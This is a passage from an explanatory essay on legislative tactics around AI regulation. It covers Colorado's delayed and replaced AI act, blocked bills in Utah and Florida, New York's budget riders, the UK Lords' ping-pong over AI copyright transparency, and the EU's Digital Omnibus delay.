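Colorado legislators could not agree on a rewrite in 2025, so they moved the start date from February to June 30, 2026. The delay, seemingly the mildest kind of weakening amendment, left every duty in the text but gave the law's opponents another session in which to rewrite it. In the meantime, President Trump issued his executive order against state AI laws, and the AI company xAI challenged the Colorado act in federal court. The state's attorney general said he would not enforce the act that summer while its replacement was pending,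 according to Lowenstein Sandler's *Colorado's AI Landscape*.

On May 14, 2026, Polis signed a replacement, SB 26-189. The 2024 act never took effect (Morrison Foerster, *Colorado Hits Reset on AI Regulation*, 2026). The new law, due to take effect on January 1, 2027, drops the duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination (DLA Piper, *Colorado pulls back on AI regulation*, 2026). It also leaves out bias audits and a diversity provision that the Justice Department had challenged (Bloomberg Law, *Overhaul of Colorado AI Bias Law Headed to Polis for Signature*, 2026).

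The remaining provisions are mostly about information. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute Focused on Transparency* (2026) explains that companies will have to give consumers disclosures, documentation and certain rights when an automated tool "materially influences" an important decision. That could still help someone who suspects that a program rejected their job application unfairly. But the central duty of the 2024 act is gone, so for people who supported the act because of it, the rewrite is hard to distinguish from a repeal.

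The delay probably made this easier. A law in force gains defenders, including people who have used it and companies that have already paid to comply. Colorado's law had neither, but Polis's opposition might have been enough to undo it even if it had taken effect.

### Utah and Florida bills that never got a vote

Doug Fiefia, a Republican state representative in Utah and former Google executive, proposed HB 286, a narrow frontier AI bill, in 2026. It would have required the largest developers to publish safety and child-protection plans, protected whistleblowers, and capped penalties at $1 million, according to PYMNTS. A House committee approved it unanimously.

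On February 12, the White House wrote to Kirk Cullimore, the Republican majority leader of the Utah Senate, that it was "categorically opposed" to the bill and considered it "unfixable". Axios' *Scoop* (2026) published the letter's contents three days later. The bill was still in the House. Utah Public Radio (2026) reported that Casey Snider, the House majority leader, moved to "circle" it (Utah's term for setting a bill aside during floor debate) and that it never got a final vote.

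By calling the bill unfixable, the White House ruled out a weakening amendment. It did not ask Fiefia to raise a threshold or drop a duty, so he had no concession to offer. Melissa McKay of the Child First Policy Center, who supported the bill, blamed its death on the confusion caused by a "mid-session attack memo". Her account fits both the timing and the fate of Utah's other AI bills, since News From The States' *White House blocks Utah AI bill* reported that measures on deepfakes and companion chatbots were still advancing. Utah's leaders were evidently willing to regulate AI, but not in the way the White House opposed.

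Florida is a plainer case of negative agenda control. The state senate passed an AI Bill of Rights that Governor Ron DeSantis supported. Daniel Perez, the House speaker, then told reporters that he would not bring it up and that he shared the White House's view of state AI laws, according to Axios' *White House puts red state AI laws under scrutiny* (2026). Outsiders usually have to infer that a leader is blocking a bill, but Perez announced it. Still, nobody knows whether a majority of the Florida House would have passed the bill.

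### New York's budget riders

New York's rules for AI companions, chatbots that simulate a friend or partner, became law in May 2025 as Part U of a budget bill on transportation, economic development and environmental conservation (Mondaq's *New York Is Protecting Its Consumers One Budget at a Time*). Operators must remind users that they are not talking to a human and must have a plan for responding when a user mentions suicide. The state attorney general can fine companies that do not comply, and the fines help fund a suicide prevention network that the same budget created (BTPM's *NY lawmakers ban AI deepfakes of minors and require disclaimers* (2025)).

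The link between fines and the new network gave Part U some connection to the budget, but other provisions had less. Frankfurt Kurnit's *New York's SFY 2025-26 Budget* describes rules on chatbots, personalized pricing, store refunds and subscription cancellations as "tucked into" the same budget.

New York's 2025 companion rules seem to have been popular but crowded out, like the provisions that Reynolds and Hanson's interviewees described in Congress. The budget was going to pass, and using it spared the sponsors from having to get a separate bill through both chambers. Nothing suggests that the rules needed the budget because lawmakers disliked them. A year later, lawmakers passed a separate, stricter bill that would make companion chatbot operators check users' ages (MultiState's *New York Passes Sweeping AI Legislation Targeting Chatbots and Pricing* (2026)).

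### Whether single-subject rules stop riders

Most state constitutions limit each bill to a single subject, a rule aimed at riders. Many also require a bill's title to state its subject, so the public can tell what the bill is about.

New York's version is much narrower than most and covers only private and local bills. A separate clause of the state constitution bars provisions unrelated to spending from the governor's appropriation bills. Part U avoided that clause because it was in one of the policy bills that accompany the appropriations. The constitution therefore hardly restricts the practice in New York, the state that has put the most AI law into its budget.

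Where a general rule exists, courts enforce it after a bill has passed, sometimes firmly. In 2000, Minnesota's highest court struck a wage rule for school construction out of a large tax law and left the rest of the law standing. But judges are usually reluctant to overturn legislation on such grounds, and almost any two provisions share a subject if it is described broadly enough, as when a chatbot rule and a refund rule both count as "consumer protection".

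The rules may do more good than the court cases show, since drafters who expect a lawsuit can leave a rider out, and there may be no record of that decision. They may also do some harm, because a strict rule would block honest trades as well as riders that most members oppose. The rules don't give legislators a separate vote on a provision. Someone has to sue, possibly years later, and a judge then decides whether it belonged in the bill.

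### How the UK Parliament rules out wrecking amendments

In the House of Commons, the person chairing a debate decides which amendments members can discuss and vote on. According to the Institute for Government's *How are bills amended by parliament?*, the chair may refuse amendments that are vague, late or outside the bill's scope, as well as what it calls wrecking amendments, which would make the bill unworkable or contradictory.

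That definition concerns what an amendment would do to the bill, whereas the usual political meaning concerns why someone proposed it. A 1989 ruling shows the difference. The Speaker had refused amendments to the Citizens' Compensation Bill because they "amounted to a wrecking of the Bill" that the House had already approved in principle. Lawrence Cunliffe, the member in charge of the bill, then added his own name to them, and the government's Solicitor General spoke warmly of one. Cunliffe clearly did not want to destroy his own bill, but the Speaker reconsidered the amendments and still refused them, saying that this was a matter of order and not of his discretion to select (Hansard (1989)).

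The rule would not block most of the killer amendments that political scientists study. The Powell amendment, for example, was clear, workable and relevant to school funding, so a chair who looks only for contradictions in the text would have had no reason to refuse it. Party discipline and the Speaker's wider power to choose among amendments that are in order give British governments more protection.

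The House of Lords, the unelected second chamber, has no such gatekeeper. Its clerks advise on whether an amendment is relevant, but only the House can decide. According to UK Parliament guidance, there is no authority "that can in advance rule an amendment out of order". One peer, Lord Jenkin, said in a debate on Lords reform that wrecking amendments were "not a formal part of the machinery" there, though members recognized one when they saw it (Parallel Parliament's *House of Lords Reform Bill [HL]*). The Lords also does not use the timetables that let the government limit debate in the Commons. A determined peer can therefore get a vote on nearly any relevant proposal.

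### The Data (Use and Access) Bill

Beeban Kidron, a film director and independent peer, used that freedom in 2025. The government's Data (Use and Access) Bill covered matters such as sharing customer data and digital records. Kidron wanted the bill to make AI companies reveal which copyrighted works they had trained their models on, so that writers and musicians could enforce rights they already had.

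The Lords added Kidron's proposal to the bill, and the government removed it in a Commons committee in March. On May 7 the government added copyright and AI to the bill's official description of its purposes, without a vote (TheyWorkForYou's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). That change made it hard to dismiss her proposal as a rider. The government had promised a report and an economic assessment on the subject, but no duties for companies.

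Both chambers must agree on one text, so a bill moves between them until they do, a process known as ping-pong. UK Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* sets out three more versions that Kidron offered, each less demanding than the one before.

| Lords amendment | What it would have required | Why the Commons rejected it | Recorded vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 49B | Rules, in draft within 12 months of the act, making AI companies publish what they train on | Cost to public funds | Commons 297–168 to remove it |
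| 49D | Similar rules, in draft within six months of the government's report, with enforcement optional | Cost to public funds | Lords 287–118 to add it |
| 49F | A ministerial statement and a draft bill on transparency within three months of the report | Unnecessary | Commons 317–185 to reject it |

The first two rejections relied on financial privilege, the Commons' claim to the final word on taxes and public spending. When MPs cite it, they give no other reason, and by convention the Lords do not insist on the same amendment, though they can offer a different one. MPs can waive privilege and accept an amendment. On May 22 the chair told them that if they agreed to 49D, she would record that the Commons had done so (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [Lords]* (2025)). The government chose to invoke privilege, and Kidron complained that it had set "a very low bar" for what counted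 as a cost.

Kidron in effect weakened her own amendment to get around the Commons' financial privilege. The first version put a duty on AI companies, but by the third the only duty was on ministers, who would have had to publish a draft bill that Parliament might never pass. The Commons still rejected it, so cost had not been the government's main objection.

Ministers argued that they had received 11,500 responses to a consultation on AI and copyright and should not decide the outcome before reading them. Kidron answered that delay was a decision, because companies would go on using people's work and the owners could not sue without knowing who had taken it. Both arguments have some merit. But the government never explained well why it could not take a power to act later without promising to use it. When Lord Forsyth asked, the minister replied only that existing powers were enough.

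On June 4 peers had to decide whether to insist on 49F. If each chamber insists on its own position and neither offers an alternative, a bill falls. The government could not have used the Parliament Acts, which let the Commons override the Lords in some cases, because this bill had started in the Lords. The minister, Maggie Jones, warned that peers who insisted would be trying to collapse a bill that was worth £10 billion to the economy and included new offenses for sexual deepfakes. Lord Knight voted with the government on the issue for the first time, partly because he thought the chambers were "perilously close to losing an important Bill".

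Kidron denied trying to wreck anything. She pointed out that the Commons could accept her amendment, replace it or let the bill fall, and said she would accept whatever it chose (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). She was probably sincere, and her statement helped defend the Lords against a charge of defying the elected chamber. The government could also infer from it that rejecting her amendment again would be safe.

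The Lords insisted, and on June 10 the Commons insisted too, but offered changes to save the bill. The government's report would now be due within nine months of the act instead of twelve, and ministers would have to publish a progress statement within six (Parallel Parliament's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]* (2025)). Jones acknowledged that the government had offered the same amendments in the Lords a week earlier. The last round therefore gained peers nothing in the text of the bill, although the government also promised a working group of members from all parties.

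Lord Berkeley, a composer, made one more attempt on June 11. His amendment would have changed copyright law directly, so that owners could enforce it themselves at no cost to the government. He withdrew it after hearing that Kidron would not vote for it, and told the House that "enough probably is enough" (Westminster Brief's *Data (Use and Access) Bill [HL]*). The bill became law on June 19 without a transparency duty (Vaz (2025)).

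The episode resembles the US Senate's vote on the AI moratorium in that an AI provision inside a larger bill was voted on separately, though here more than once. Ping-pong separates a disputed provision from the rest of the bill almost automatically, because the chambers have already agreed on everything else. Peers lacked a credible threat, however. Members who will not risk losing the bill can make a government vote against them repeatedly, but each vote causes it only delay and some embarrassment.

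### The EU's Digital Omnibus

The EU's AI Act entered into force in August 2024, but its duties apply in stages. The rules for most high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring, were due to apply from August 2, 2026 (CMS's *The EU's Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026)). In November 2025 the European Commission proposed to postpone them as part of a package called the Digital Omnibus. Taylor Wessing's *The EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) attributes the proposal to late technical standards, unclear governance and higher-than-expected compliance costs.

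Negotiators for the European Parliament and the Council, which represents the member governments, reached a deal on May 7, 2026 (Agence Europe's *EU Council and European Parliament reach agreement to simplify AI rules*). It postponed the high-risk duties to December 2, 2027, or to August 2, 2028, for AI built into regulated products. It also banned AI "nudification" apps, which make fake nude images of real people, after a scandal over images made with Grok, xAI's chatbot. Michael McNamara, one of Parliament's lead negotiators, called the ban "a key part of the Parliament's mandate" (PubAffairs Bruxelles' *AI Act*). Both institutions still had to formally approve the deal and intended to do so before August 2.

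As in Colorado, lawmakers had passed strict duties with a distant start date and then had to decide, as the date approached, whether to let them start on time. If the talks failed, companies would have to obey the rules without the standards that were supposed to explain how. Suppose a member with the deciding vote wanted a six-month delay and thought that starting on time without standards would be as bad as an 18-month delay. That member would have accepted any delay shorter than 18 months, including the 16 months that negotiators agreed on for most systems. If the standards had been ready and starting on time had seemed only as bad as a nine-month delay, the same member would have voted against a 16-month delay.

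The deadline helped supporters of delay by making failed talks look worse to members in the middle. But members who were happy for the rules to start on time could get what they wanted by letting the talks run out, so if the deal needed their votes, they could ask for something in return. The nudification ban may have been part of such an exchange, but after the Grok scandal many supporters of delay probably wanted it too.

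The ban made the package easier to defend, because a member who voted to postpone protections against biased hiring software could tell voters they had also voted against fake nude images. It was not really a rider, since the ban and the delay amended the same law.

### Who can force a separate vote

Legislatures differ a good deal in who can demand a separate vote on a rider.

| Legislature | Who can get a separate vote on an attached provision |
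|---|---|
| US House | Usually only the majority's leaders, through the Rules Committee |
| US Senate | Any senator, on a reconciliation bill; otherwise it usually takes the leader's agreement |
| US state legislatures | Mostly the majority's leaders, though rules vary |
| UK House of Commons | The Speaker, within a timetable the government proposes |
| UK House of Lords | Almost any peer |
| European Parliament | A majority, if the text is a deal with the Council |

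The Lords gives individual members the most power. When a bill is in committee, the House has to agree to each clause, and any peer can oppose one. Some bills go to a Grand Committee, which holds no votes, but peers can then raise the matter at the next stage. A single determined peer could therefore force a vote on a clause like New York's Part U.

MPs have less control. Once the time for debating amendments runs out, the Speaker puts only certain questions to a vote, including those on amendments the Speaker has picked for separate decision. In one exchange recorded in Westminster Brief's *Point of Order*, an MP objected that a member who had signed a new clause had wanted a vote on it but did not get one. MPs do have one advantage over members of the US House, which is that they can reject a Lords amendment and keep the rest of the bill, as they did with Kidron's. However, they cannot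 object to a Lords amendment merely for being irrelevant, according to UK Parliament's *Rules on Lords Amendments*.

In the European Parliament, political groups can ask for separate votes on parts of a text. Once negotiators have made a deal with the Council, though, members are under pressure to vote on it whole, because any change would reopen the talks. In 2019, opponents of the copyright directive wanted separate votes on its most disputed articles, including one on filtering what people upload. Members first had to decide whether to consider any amendments, and they refused by 317 votes to 312. The directive then passed unchanged.
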